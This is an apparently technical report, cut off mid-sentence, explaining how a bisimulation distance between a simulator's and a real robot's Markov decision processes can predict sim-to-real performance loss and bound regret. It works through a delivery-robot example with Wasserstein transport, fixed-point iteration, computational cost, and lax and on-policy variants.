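# Predicting sim-to-real transfer with a bisimulation distance between Markov decision processes

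## What has to be predicted before a policy leaves the simulator

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. A physical robot would need a great many trials, so engineers usually do the training in a simulator, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. They then load the finished policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, onto the real robot. Researchers call this step sim-to-real transfer.

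No simulator copies the world exactly, so a policy that does well in simulation may do worse in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) calls the difference between the two environments the "reality gap" and attributes it to friction, contact, flexing joints, falling battery voltage, sensor noise and other causes. One proposed way to predict the resulting loss in performance is the bisimulation distance, a recursive measure that compares simulator and reality state by state and gives an upper bound on that loss.

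Running the policy on the robot, the obvious alternative to prediction, is slow because few trials can run in parallel and somebody often has to log each outcome and reset the scene. That is why most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a policy that scores well in simulation by exploiting errors in the physics can endanger the robot and anyone near it in a real trial.

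A single failed trial on the real system is weak evidence about whether the simulator was at fault, because other factors also affect the result. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks*, list the learning algorithm, the neural network and the number of training iterations among them. The effect can be large. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to walk, using one program and two random seeds, and tested 13 snapshots of the policy on the real robot as it stepped in place. The snapshots with higher training rewards tended, if anything, to do worse. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a peg-insertion task, some seeds produced a policy that dropped the peg above the hole and caught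 it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on hardware, while policies from other seeds transferred more reliably.

### A robot with two routes

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state from a given state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

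As an example, a delivery robot starts at a dock and has to reach a packing station. It has two actions, fast and slow. The fast route crosses a smooth ramp and takes one step, but the robot may slip and get stuck for good. The slow route runs through a corridor, takes two steps and never fails. Once the robot reaches the station it stays there, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step at the station and 0 elsewhere. The MDP has four states: dock, corridor, station and stuck. In the simulator, the fast route succeeds with probability 0.95.

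The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, and here γ is 0.9. The value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onward under some policy π. At the station this sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and when the robot is stuck it is 0.

Nobody has to add up endless series for every state, because the value of a state follows from the values of the states after it. That relation is the Bellman equation:

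V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V^π(s′)

Here R is the reward, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies the same equation with the policy's action replaced by the action that maximizes the right-hand side. In the example, the corridor has value 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the slow route from the dock has value 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The fast route has value 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) = 8.55. If training in this simulator works, the robot learns to take the fast route.

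An MDP assumes that the robot knows which state it is in. Real robots rely on cameras and other sensors, so Aljalbout and colleagues use an extended version in which the robot receives observations instead of states. The plain MDP is enough to define the quantities that follow.

### Regret and the performance gap

We now have two MDPs, the simulator MDP in which the policy was trained and the real MDP that describes the building where the robot will work. Suppose the real ramp is more slippery than the simulated one, so the fast route succeeds with probability 0.92 on a dry day and 0.80 on a wet day. The corridor behaves as it does in the simulator.

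| | Simulator | Real, dry ramp | Real, wet ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fast route succeeds | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Value of the fast route from the dock | 8.55 | 8.28 | 7.20 |
| Value of the slow route from the dock | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Performance gap of the fast policy | – | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| Regret of the fast policy | – | 0 | 0.90 |

The performance gap is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute value of this difference. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the real score from the simulated score and keeps the sign, which shows whether the simulator overestimated or underestimated the policy's performance.

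Regret is the value lost by following the transferred policy instead of the best policy for the real MDP. At state s, it is V*(s) − V^π(s), with both values computed in the real MDP. Theorists usually take the largest such loss over all states.

On the dry day the robot's return is 8.28, lower than the 8.55 predicted in simulation, but the fast route is still the best choice. The regret is therefore zero, and further training would not help. On the wet day the slow route is better, so the robot's regret for taking the fast route is 0.9.

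The performance gap can also be zero when the regret is not. Suppose a simulator models the wet ramp perfectly, at 0.80, but makes the corridor two steps too long. The slow route is then worth only 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56, in simulation, so training picks the fast route at 7.2. The robot also scores 7.2 in reality, so the performance gap is zero, but the regret is 0.9. Comparing simulated and real scores for the deployed policy would not reveal the simulator's error, because the robot never takes the slow route.

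A simulator's errors can also be harmless. A robot that always takes the slow route scores 8.1 in every column of the table, however badly the simulator models the ramp. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that successful transfer does not require an exact replica of the world, because a policy may be insensitive to the places where the two environments differ. Training does not favour such policies by default, because it searches for the highest simulated value. An error that makes a route look better than it is therefore makes training more likely to choose that route.

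### Two ways to compare predictions of the next state

Predicting regret requires a measure of how far the simulator's probabilities are from the real ones. The simplest is the total variation distance, the share of probability that two distributions place differently. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. In the simulator, the fast route on the wet day leads to the station with probability 0.95 and to getting stuck with probability 0.05. In reality, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, so the distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

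A second building adds a parking bay next to the station. The robot rolls from the bay into the station one step later, so the bay is worth 9. In this building the robot reaches the station with probability 0.80, ends up in the bay with probability 0.15, and gets stuck with probability 0.05, just as often as in the simulator. The total variation distance is again 0.15, but a robot that overshoots into the bay loses only one step of reward, while a stuck robot loses all of it. Total variation distance depends only on how much probability moves to different states, not on how much less those states are worth.

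The Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich metric or earth mover's distance, accounts for how different the states are. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, explain it as a shipping problem. Each state has a supply of probability under the first distribution and a demand under the second, and there is a fixed price per unit for shipping probability from one state to another. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total price of meeting every demand, which is the minimum of Σ λᵢⱼ · d(sᵢ, sⱼ), where λᵢⱼ is the amount shipped from state i to state j and d is the price per unit.

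The prices have to come from somewhere. For the robot, let the price between two states be the difference in their value:

- station and stuck, 10
- station and bay, 1
- bay and stuck, 9

On the wet ramp, 0.15 of the probability has to move from station to stuck, at a total transport cost of 1.5. In the building with the bay, the optimal plan leaves the stuck probability where it is and moves 0.15 from station to bay, at a transport cost of 0.15. Moving 0.05 from stuck to bay and making up the shortfall from the station would raise the transport cost to 1.05, and the definition uses the minimum.

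The Wasserstein distance is ten times larger for one building than for the other, while the total variation distance is the same for both. Discounted by one step, the Wasserstein distances of 1.5 and 0.15 become 1.35 and 0.135, exactly the amounts by which the fast route's real value falls short of 8.55 in the two buildings.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions depends on a chosen distance between states. If that distance were 1 for every pair of different states, the Wasserstein distance would reduce to total variation distance, which *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) calls "overly strong" for this reason. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) explains that total variation distance is zero only when two distributions agree on every state, whereas the Wasserstein distance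 is zero as soon as they agree on groups of states that are at distance zero from each other. The chosen distance between states therefore determines what counts as an error. Physical distance would be a poor choice for the robot, since it would treat being stuck very close to the station as almost the same as reaching it. The bisimulation distance avoids the choice by deriving the distances between states from the rewards and transitions.

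### What a predictor is for

An engineer may compute a number before deployment to guarantee a maximum loss, to rank candidate simulators, or to estimate one policy's score in the real world. A number that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

A guarantee is an upper bound on regret. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves such a bound for any policy transferred from the simulator, whether or not it was trained well. The bound can never be lower than the actual regret, but it can be much higher. No state in the robot's world is worth more than 10, so "the regret is at most 10" holds for every policy and every simulator, and so doesn't help with any decision. Badithela and colleagues make the same point about success rates, noting that an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true rate.

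Ranking simulators requires less accuracy, since only the order has to be right. An engineer who has several simulators and time to train in only one can use predicted losses that are all ten times too large, as long as the smallest belongs to the best simulator. It still matters whether the loss is the performance gap or the regret. For example, the simulator with the overlong corridor could be compared with a second one that models the corridor correctly but gives the fast route a 0.85 chance of success on a wet ramp, where the true chance is 0.80. In the second simulator the fast route is worth 7.65 and the slow route 8.1, so training picks the slow route, which also scores 8.1 in reality and has no regret. The policy trained in the first simulator has a regret of 0.9, even though the performance gap is zero for both policies.

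Researchers running real-robot experiments usually judge a simulator by whether it ranks a set of policies in the same order as the real robots do. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) does this for five robot policies that take camera images and verbal instructions as input, using three simulators and nine tabletop tasks. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the simulators averaged 0.70 (REALM), 0.58 (VLA-Arena) and 0.40 (SIMPLER). When only the wording of the instructions varied, however, VLA-Arena scored 1 and REALM scored 0.60. The real order is itself uncertain, because it rests on five real trials per policy, task and type of change.

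The prediction also depends on how success is defined. Khor and Weng ran five walking policies over soft, slippery ground, and the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot when the score combined posture, joint movement and staying upright. When the score measured only how steady the torso was, the agreement dropped to −0.3.

Estimating a policy's return is harder than ranking policies, because the number itself has to be right. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a robot's workspace as a simulation from a short video and ran three policies in both places. The simulation ranked the policies in the same order as the real robot on both tasks, but its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in five of the six cases. With 15 trials per policy and task, 7 points is about one trial, so chance could explain any one shortfall, but it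 less easily explains all five. The ranking test was also easy, since a random order of three policies would be right one time in six.

A simulator that is consistently too harsh can still help estimate real performance if somebody measures how harsh it is. Badithela and colleagues run a policy in many simulated scenes and a few real ones, each paired with a simulated copy. They average the simulated scores, then add the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs. If the policy scores 70 per cent over a thousand simulated scenes, and the real robot does 10 points better on average than its simulated copy in the paired ones, the estimate is 80 per cent. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials and any simulator, but with a very poor simulator the interval is no narrower than one from real trials alone. In their experiments,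 the method needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials to reach an equally tight interval.

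## Computing the distance when both models are known

Computing the bisimulation distance exactly requires the full rewards and transitions of both MDPs. Engineers almost never have the full real MDP, but this report presents the exact calculation first because any distance they compute from real data approximates the exact one.

A slightly different building lets us work through every step by hand. The delivery robot starts at A, where it earns nothing, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The robot can still go fast or slow, but either action now takes one step and leads to one of four places:

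- G, a packing station with a reward of 1 for ever
- C, a second packing station, which behaves exactly like G
- B, where the robot is broken and earns 0 for ever
- M, the end of the slow route, with a reward of 0.85 for ever

Once the robot is in one of these places, it stays there whatever it does. The slow action always leads to M. The engineer has several candidate simulators, and two of them, simulators 1 and 3, are enough for this calculation. Both have the right rewards and the right slow route, but their fast actions differ from the real one:

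| Where the fast action leads | G | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Simulator 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

G and C are worth 10, M is worth 8.5 and B is worth 0. From A, the slow action is worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65 in all three models. The fast action is worth 7.2 in reality and in simulator 3, and 9 in simulator 1.

### A test for exact equivalence

Bisimulation is a strict test of whether two states behave alike. It comes from concurrency theory, the study of computing processes that run side by side, where Larsen and Skou introduced it in 1991. Givan, Dean and Greig carried it over to MDPs in 2003. Their definition sorts states into classes, and the sorting is a bisimulation if any two states in the same class have, for every action,

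- the same immediate reward, and
- the same total probability of moving into each class.

Two states are bisimilar if at least one such sorting puts them in the same class. The second condition concerns whole classes, so two states can be bisimilar even if they never lead to the same state.

A program can find the classes by starting with all states in one class and splitting it until both conditions hold. For the real robot, the first split separates states by reward, giving {G, C}, {M} and {A, B}. The second split separates A from B, because A leads to other classes and B does not. G and C stay together. The procedure takes on the order of |A|·|S|³ operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

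The same test works on a combined list of the states of simulator 3 and reality. State A in simulator 3 is bisimilar to the real A because in both models the fast action reaches a packing station with probability 0.8 and breaks the robot with probability 0.2. State A in simulator 1 is not bisimilar to the real A.

Ferns and colleagues, who first presented their metric at a conference in 2004, objected that this test is too strict for practical use. A model's probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates, but bisimulation requires the probabilities in the two models to match exactly. If simulator 3 broke the robot with probability 0.2001 instead of 0.2, its A would no longer be bisimilar to the real one, although the fast action would lose only 0.0009 in value. An engineer's simulator would almost always fail the test, whether it was good or terrible.

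### From a yes-or-no test to a distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced each of the two conditions with a measurement. Instead of asking whether the rewards are equal, they take the difference between them. Instead of asking whether the probabilities of reaching each class are equal, they take the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states. Their metric for two states of one MDP is

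d(s, s′) = max over a of { c_R · |R(s,a) − R(s′,a)| + c_T · W₁(P(·|s,a), P(·|s′,a); d) }

Here P(·|s,a) is the distribution of next states, W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, and the d after the semicolon means that W₁ uses d to measure the distance between next states. The constants c_R and c_T weight the reward and transition terms and must sum to at most 1. Ferns and colleagues proved that two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. If the probabilities change slightly, the distance also changes only slightly.

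The formula takes the maximum over actions because, in the Bellman equation, a state's optimal value is a maximum over actions. Two maxima can differ by no more than the largest difference between their matching terms, so the action on which two states differ most bounds the gap between their optimal values, whichever actions are optimal.

Ferns and colleagues suggested c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ as natural weights, which keep every distance between 0 and 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Later papers often use c_T = γ and c_R = 1, so that the distance is in the same units as the value function. In the robot example, the distance between G and B is 1 with the first pair of weights and 10 with the second. The rest of the example uses the second pair.

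The bisimulation distance was originally designed to shrink large MDPs by merging states that are close together. Its formula compares two states of the same MDP, so it needs one more step before it can compare a simulator with the real world.

### Two MDPs at once

One way to compute the distance is to combine the two MDPs into one. In a 2006 technical report at McGill University, Phillips put the states of both into a single list, called a disjoint union, and applied the existing metric to that list. The robot's two sets of five states become one set of ten, and no action leads from a simulator state to a real one.

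Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used distances between the states of a small task and those of a large one to decide which actions to carry over. Their theoretical guarantee covers only the optimal policy of the small task and the effect of a single action, according to Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*. A 2016 paper by Song and colleagues also used a distance of this kind, with experiments but little theory. Tao and colleagues set out to supply the missing theory. For a state s of the first MDP and a state s′ of the second, they define

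d(s, s′) = max over a of { |R₁(s,a) − R₂(s′,a)| + γ · W₁(P₁(·|s,a), P₂(·|s′,a); d) }

They call this the generalized bisimulation metric. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two MDPs, and a transport plan now moves probability from simulator states to real states. The MDPs may have different numbers of states, but in this version they must have the same actions and discount factor.

The formula of Tao and colleagues gives the same distances between simulator and real states as Phillips's union. In the union, each model's states lead only to states in the same model, so the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of a simulator state and a real state depends only on distances between simulator states and real states. These distances therefore satisfy the formula by themselves. Phillips's older method also computes distances within the simulator and within reality, which the comparison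 doesn't use.

Skipping those distances reduces the number of ordered pairs from 100 to 25 in the robot example. Tao and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction from |S₁ + S₂|² to |S₁|·|S₂|, a factor of four for two MDPs of equal size. They also point out that, in the union, the total variation distance between the next-state distributions of a simulator state and a real state is always 1, because the two distributions have no state in common. Keeping the two sets separate and matching states by name makes it possible to use total variation as a substitute that is faster to compute.

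### Working the example by hand

The unknown d appears on both sides of the formula, as the value function does in the Bellman equation, and can be computed by the same kind of iteration. The iteration starts with a distance of zero between every simulator state and every real state. Each round, which we call a sweep, substitutes the current distances for d on the right-hand side to get a new set.

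In the first sweep, the transport term is zero, so only reward differences count. The distance between the simulator's G and the real B is 1. In the second sweep it is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because the robot stays in G in one model and in B in the other. The third sweep gives 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, and the distance approaches 10 with further sweeps. The distance between G and M rises in the same way from 0.15 towards 1.5. The distance between G and C stays at zero.

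At A, rewards are the same in both models, so all of the distance comes from the next states. Each sweep solves one transport problem for the fast action and one for the slow action. The slow action leads to M in both models, so its transport cost is zero. In simulator 1 the fast action always leads to G, so only one transport plan is possible. It moves 0.8 of the probability from G to the real G, at distance zero, and 0.2 from G to the real B, at the current distance between those two states. Once that distance has reached 10, the transport cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the distance at A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

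Simulator 3 allows more than one transport plan. It puts probability 0.6 on G, 0.2 on C and 0.2 on B, while the real robot has 0.8 on G and 0.2 on B. Moving C's probability to the real B and B's to the real G would have a transport cost of 4. The optimal plan moves C's probability to the real G and matches B with B, which has a transport cost of 0. The distance at A is therefore 0, although simulator 3 sends the robot to C instead of G a fifth of the time.

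Finding the optimal plan is a linear program, an optimization problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the shipped amounts λᵢⱼ, which must be nonnegative and add up to the right probability at each simulator state and each real state. With five states on each side, there are 25 unknowns.

Every such problem has a dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value. The dual assigns a number μᵢ to each simulator state and νⱼ to each real state, such that μᵢ − νⱼ never exceeds the unit transport cost between the two states. For any such numbers, the sum of the μs weighted by the simulator's probabilities, minus the sum of the νs weighted by the real ones, is at most the minimum transport cost. For simulator 1, we can use the state values as these numbers, which gives 10 × 1 − (10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 2. The plan above also has a cost of 2, so it is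 optimal.

| Sweep | G to real B | G to real M | A of simulator 1 to real A | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.285 | 0.18 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.407 | 0.342 | 7.29 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.977 | 1.10 | 3.49 |
| 66 | 9.99 | 1.499 | 1.798 | 0.0096 |
| Limit | 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

The distance at A lags one sweep behind the distance from G to B because the rewards differ one step after A. In a long task, a difference 50 steps away takes about 50 sweeps to affect the distance at the start.

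### When to stop

The last column of the table comes from a theorem of Tao and colleagues. After n sweeps the computed distance falls short of the true one by at most

γⁿ · R̄ / (1 − γ)

where R̄ is the largest difference in reward between any simulator state and any real state under the same action. In the example R̄ is 1, so the limit is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 0.01 at the 66th sweep. The distance from G to B has exactly this error at every sweep. The distance at A converges faster and comes within 0.01 after 51 sweeps, but the theorem has to allow for the slowest pair.

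Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ because the formula is a contraction. If every distance estimate is wrong by at most e, the minimum transport cost is also wrong by at most e, and multiplying by γ leaves an error of at most γe. Convergence takes more sweeps as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and the same R̄, getting the error below 0.01 takes 917 sweeps.

An iteration that starts from zero approaches the true distance from below, so stopping early gives a distance that is too small, which is unsafe for anyone who needs an upper limit on a loss. After ten sweeps, the computed distance at A in simulator 1 is 1.10, while the true distance is 1.8. Adding the maximum possible error of 3.49 gives 4.59, a valid but loose upper limit on the distance.

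A program may also stop when two successive sweeps differ by less than some threshold, as does the algorithm that Tao and colleagues published in December 2025. The remaining error can be larger than that threshold. The later changes add up to at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change, so with γ = 0.9 the true distance can be nine times the last change away. In the example, the distance from G to B reaches this bound.

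### What the calculation costs

Each sweep solves one linear program for every combination of simulator state, real state and action. The robot example needs 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 programs per sweep, or 3,300 for 66 sweeps, which a laptop can solve almost instantly. For two MDPs with 1,000 states each and ten actions, one sweep needs ten million linear programs with a million unknowns each.

In their earlier paper on wireless networks, Tao and colleagues estimate that one linear program takes time on the order of |S|² log |S| and a sweep takes |A|·|S|⁴ log |S|. The number of sweeps for an error of δ is ln(δ(1 − γ)/R̄) / ln γ. Ferns and colleagues gave the same figures in 2004 for the metric within one MDP. The time estimates for the linear program and the sweep are probably too low, because the usual worst-case figure for exact transport between two distributions over n states is n³ log n. With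 that figure, a sweep takes |A|·|S|⁵ log |S|, and doubling the number of states multiplies the time by more than 32.

An engineer who needs only the distances between states of the same name, such as A and the real A, still has to compute the others. The linear program for A uses the distance between G and B, which depends on other distances, so each sweep has to update all pairs. *MICo* (2021), a paper on learning useful descriptions of states, lists this amount of computation among the limitations of the bisimulation metric.

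Tao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which a network of base stations chooses its transmission power. By their count, the number of states is the number of base stations times the number of users times one more than the number of frequency bands. The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of bands. With ten stations, 50 users, nine bands and four power levels, there would be 5,000 states and about 2.6 million actions, and a single sweep would require solving around 66 trillion linear programs.

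The computation is much faster if both environments are deterministic. Each action then leads to exactly one state, so there is only one possible transport plan, and the transport distance is the current distance between the two next states. A sweep needs one lookup for each action and pair of states. A second metric from the 2004 paper is also much faster to compute. It first finds the exact bisimulation classes, then takes the total variation distance between the probabilities of reaching each class, which takes on the order of |A|·|S|³ operations. On the same scale, the second metric never gives a smaller distance than the first.

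The class-based shortcut is poorly suited to comparing a simulator with reality. It gives ending at M instead of G the same weight as breaking down. Small errors in the probabilities are also enough to put most simulator states and real states into separate classes, which makes the total variation distance close to 1 almost everywhere.

### Distance from a namesake, and other properties

Within one MDP, every state is at distance zero from itself, because both next-state distributions are the same and no probability has to move. Between two MDPs, states with the same name can be at a nonzero distance, because the formula compares behaviour and doesn't use names. State A of simulator 1 is at distance 1.8 from the real A, while G in the simulator is at distance zero from the real C.

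Two states with the same name can be far apart even if the simulator predicts their next states perfectly. Suppose the robot starts one step earlier, at a charging point from which both actions lead to A in every model. Simulator 1 makes no error there, but its charging point is still 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 from the real one, because the probability has to move from the simulated A to the real A, which are 1.8 apart.

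The textbook form of the dual problem uses a single number per state instead of separate μs and νs, which works only if every state is at distance zero from itself. Tao and colleagues kept the longer form in the wireless paper for this reason. A program that assumes the shared probability adds nothing to the distance would wrongly return zero for the charging point.

A theorem for MDPs with the same states and actions limits how far apart namesakes can be:

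max over s of d(s, s) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · max over s and a of { |R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a)| + γR̄/(1 − γ) · TV(P₁(·|s,a), P₂(·|s,a)) }

TV is the total variation distance. The proof uses a transport plan that keeps all shared probability in place and moves the rest the largest possible distance. When the two MDPs are identical, the right-hand side is zero, so the familiar rule holds again. For simulator 1, TV is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 18. This is ten times the true distance and exceeds 10, the largest distance possible in this example.

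The distance is symmetric if the states and their MDPs are swapped together, so the distance from a simulator state s to a real state s′ equals the distance from the real s′ to the simulator's s. Swapping only the states can change the distance. For example, the A of simulator 1 is 2.35 from the real G, whereas the G of simulator 1 is 2.8 from the real A. The second distance is larger because the real robot can break down on the way from A and the simulated one cannot.

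This explains why two of the papers appear to contradict each other. The wireless paper reported that symmetry fails in general, and the later one proved a symmetry theorem, but "symmetry" refers to a different exchange in each.

The triangle inequality also survives in an adapted form. For any third MDP, and any state s″ in it,

d₁₂(s, s′) ≤ d₁₃(s, s″) + d₃₂(s″, s′)

where the subscripts name the two MDPs that each distance compares. To prove it, Tao and colleagues join the cheapest plan from the first MDP to the third with the cheapest plan from the third to the second. The result is a valid plan from the first to the second, so the true cost cannot be higher. It also follows from the 2004 metric, applied to the union of all three MDPs, because that metric obeys the ordinary triangle inequality.

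The inequality lets an engineer bound a simulator's distance from reality through an intermediate model. At A, simulator 1 is 1.8 from simulator 3 and simulator 3 is 0 from reality, so simulator 1 is at most 1.8 from reality. The intermediate model can also be an estimate of the real MDP built from data.

In their wireless paper, which compared only two MDPs, Tao and colleagues used a weaker "quadrilateral inequality". Its path goes from the simulator to reality, back to the simulator, and to reality again, so it adds three distances instead of the triangle inequality's two.

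The distance is useful for prediction because the best value of a simulator state and the best value of a real state never differ by more than the distance between them. The proof is by induction on the sweeps of the iteration. If the inequality holds after n sweeps, the values at that stage are allowed choices for the μs and νs of the dual problem. The difference in expected value is then at most the transport cost, and adding the reward difference gives the inequality for the next sweep. At A, the best value is 9 in simulator 1 and 7.65 in reality, so the difference is 1.35, within the distance of 1.8. The difference is smaller than the distance because the best real action is slow, while the distance compares the simulator's fast action with the real fast action. Bounding regret takes a further argument, because regret also depends on which policy the robot brings from the simulator.

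### Actions that do not line up

So far the formula has compared each simulator action with the real action of the same name. This can make the distance far too large when equivalent actions have different names. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives an example of two states with the same optimal value, where the first action in one state does what the second action does in the other. The bisimulation distance between the two states equals that optimal value.

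Taylor, Precup and Panangaden had already addressed this problem with lax bisimulation, which lets an action in one state match any action in the other state that behaves like it. In the example above, the lax distance is zero.

According to *ExTra* (Santara, Mitra and colleagues, 2019), Castro and Precup built their transfer method on this idea. For each real state, the algorithm considers every simulator state together with its best action and picks the simulator state whose value minus its distance to the real state is highest. It then chooses the real action closest to that simulator state's best action. When matching states, the "pessimistic" variant uses the largest distance over the real state's actions, and the "optimistic" variant uses the smallest.

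In the robot example, the algorithm can match the real A with the A of simulator 1, where the best action is fast. The simulator's fast action is 1.8 from the real fast action but only 1.35 from the real slow one, because reaching G for certain is more like reaching M than like a 20 per cent chance of breaking down. The algorithm therefore picks the slow action for the real robot, which is the better choice. However, computing these distances requires knowing the real MDP.

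Tao and colleagues adopted lax matching in their version of December 2025, so that a simulator and a robot may have different sets of actions. First they define a distance δ between two state-action pairs, which is the reward difference plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the next states. To get from actions to states they use the Hausdorff metric, a standard distance between two sets. For each action in the first set, take the distance to its nearest counterpart in the second, and keep the largest of these. Do the same starting from the second set. The Hausdorff metric is the larger of the two results:

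H = max { max over a of min over a′ of δ(a, a′), max over a′ of min over a of δ(a, a′) }

The published formula differs in its second half, where it has the minimum over a of the maximum over a′. *ExTra* prints the same order for lax bisimulation. A comparison of the real A with itself shows the difference:

| δ between actions at the real A | fast | slow |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 0 | 2.61 |
| slow | 2.61 | 0 |

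The fast action leads with probability 0.8 to G, which is 1.5 from M, and with probability 0.2 to B, which is 8.5 from M, so δ is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 8.5) = 2.61. When the real A is compared with itself, the standard formula uses each action's nearest counterpart, which is the action itself, and gives a distance of 0. The printed formula uses each action's farthest counterpart and takes the smaller of the two distances. Both are 2.61, so it gives a distance of 2.61 between the real A and itself.

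The printed version is never smaller than the standard one, so it still bounds the difference between optimal values. But it contradicts the paper's statement that identical MDPs are at distance zero. It also breaks the proof that the new distance never exceeds the earlier one, though that proof is correct for the standard formula. Implementations should use the standard order.

For simulator 1, the standard Hausdorff version gives 1.8 at A, the same as before. The two versions differ if we swap the action labels in simulator 3, so that "fast" takes the slow route. Matching by name then gives a distance of 2.61, while the Hausdorff version gives 0 because each action still has an exact counterpart under the other name.

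The distance of zero is correct, but a policy trained in the relabelled simulator still can't be safely copied to the real robot. In the simulator, the policy learns to choose "fast", which leads to M. On the real robot, the same command takes the risky route, which is worth 7.2 instead of 7.65. The policy needs a translation table between the two sets of actions, and the transfer theorem of Tao and colleagues includes one.

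### A distance for one policy

The maximum over actions includes actions that the robot will never take. Castro and Precup called the resulting distances pessimistic. *MICo* adds that they may have little to do with how states behave under an arbitrary policy. The *Scalable methods* paper therefore introduced on-policy bisimulation, which compares two states only under a given policy. Tao and colleagues extended it to two MDPs:

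d_π(s, s′) = |R₁^π(s) − R₂^π(s′)| + γ · W₁(P₁^π(·|s), P₂^π(·|s′); d_π)

R^π and P^π are the reward and next-state distribution when the robot follows policy π, averaged over its actions if it chooses them at random. This version has no maximum over actions, so each pair of states needs only one linear program per sweep. The resulting distance bounds the performance gap, which is the difference between π's values in the two MDPs.

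If the robot always goes slow, the on-policy distance between simulator 1 and reality at A is 0, because simulator 1 is wrong only about the fast action. If the robot goes fast, the distance is 1.8, the difference between its simulated return of 9 and its real return of 7.2. The engineer has to know the policy first and recalculate the distance whenever the policy changes, so the on-policy distance is awkward for choosing a simulator before training.

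## Turning the distance into a limit on regret

At A, simulator 1 is at distance 1.8 from reality, in the same units as the robot's return. To turn this distance into a limit on the robot's loss, we first need to know how far apart the best values in the two MDPs can be, and then how well a policy from one MDP performs in the other.

### Why the distance limits the difference in optimal value

Write V₁* for the optimal value function of the simulator MDP and V₂* for that of the real MDP. For every simulator state s and every real state s′,

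|V₁*(s) − V₂*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

Ferns and colleagues proved this for two states of one MDP, and Tao and colleagues extended it to two MDPs. The proof compares two iterations that run side by side. One is the sweep that produces the distances. The other, called value iteration, produces the optimal values by starting from zero and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly:

Vⁿ⁺¹(s) = max over a of { R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s̃ | s, a) · Vⁿ(s̃) }

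The values and distances all start at zero, so the inequality holds initially. Each sweep preserves it because the current values are valid choices for the μs and νs in the dual transport problem. Negating every value gives the same bound on the opposite difference. Since the inequality holds after every sweep, it also holds in the limit.

In the robot example, the difference in value stays below the distance. After two sweeps, A is worth 0.9 in simulator 1 and 0.765 in reality, a difference of 0.135, while the distance is 0.18. After three sweeps, the difference is 0.257 and the distance is 0.342. In the limit, the difference is 1.35 and the distance is 1.8.

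The argument works only if the transport cost between two states is at least as large as the difference in their values. Using physical distance as the cost would violate this condition.

The scale of the distance depends on its weights. Some programs use c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ. With these weights, the distance at A is 0.18, which is less than the difference between the optimal values. Dividing the distance by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as the values.

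This inequality compares the best policy in the simulator with the best policy in reality. These may be different policies, so the inequality does not yet limit regret.

### From optimal values to regret

Suppose that a robot brings a policy π from the simulator. In each real state s′, it looks up the action that π takes in a corresponding simulator state f(s′). Tao and colleagues prove that

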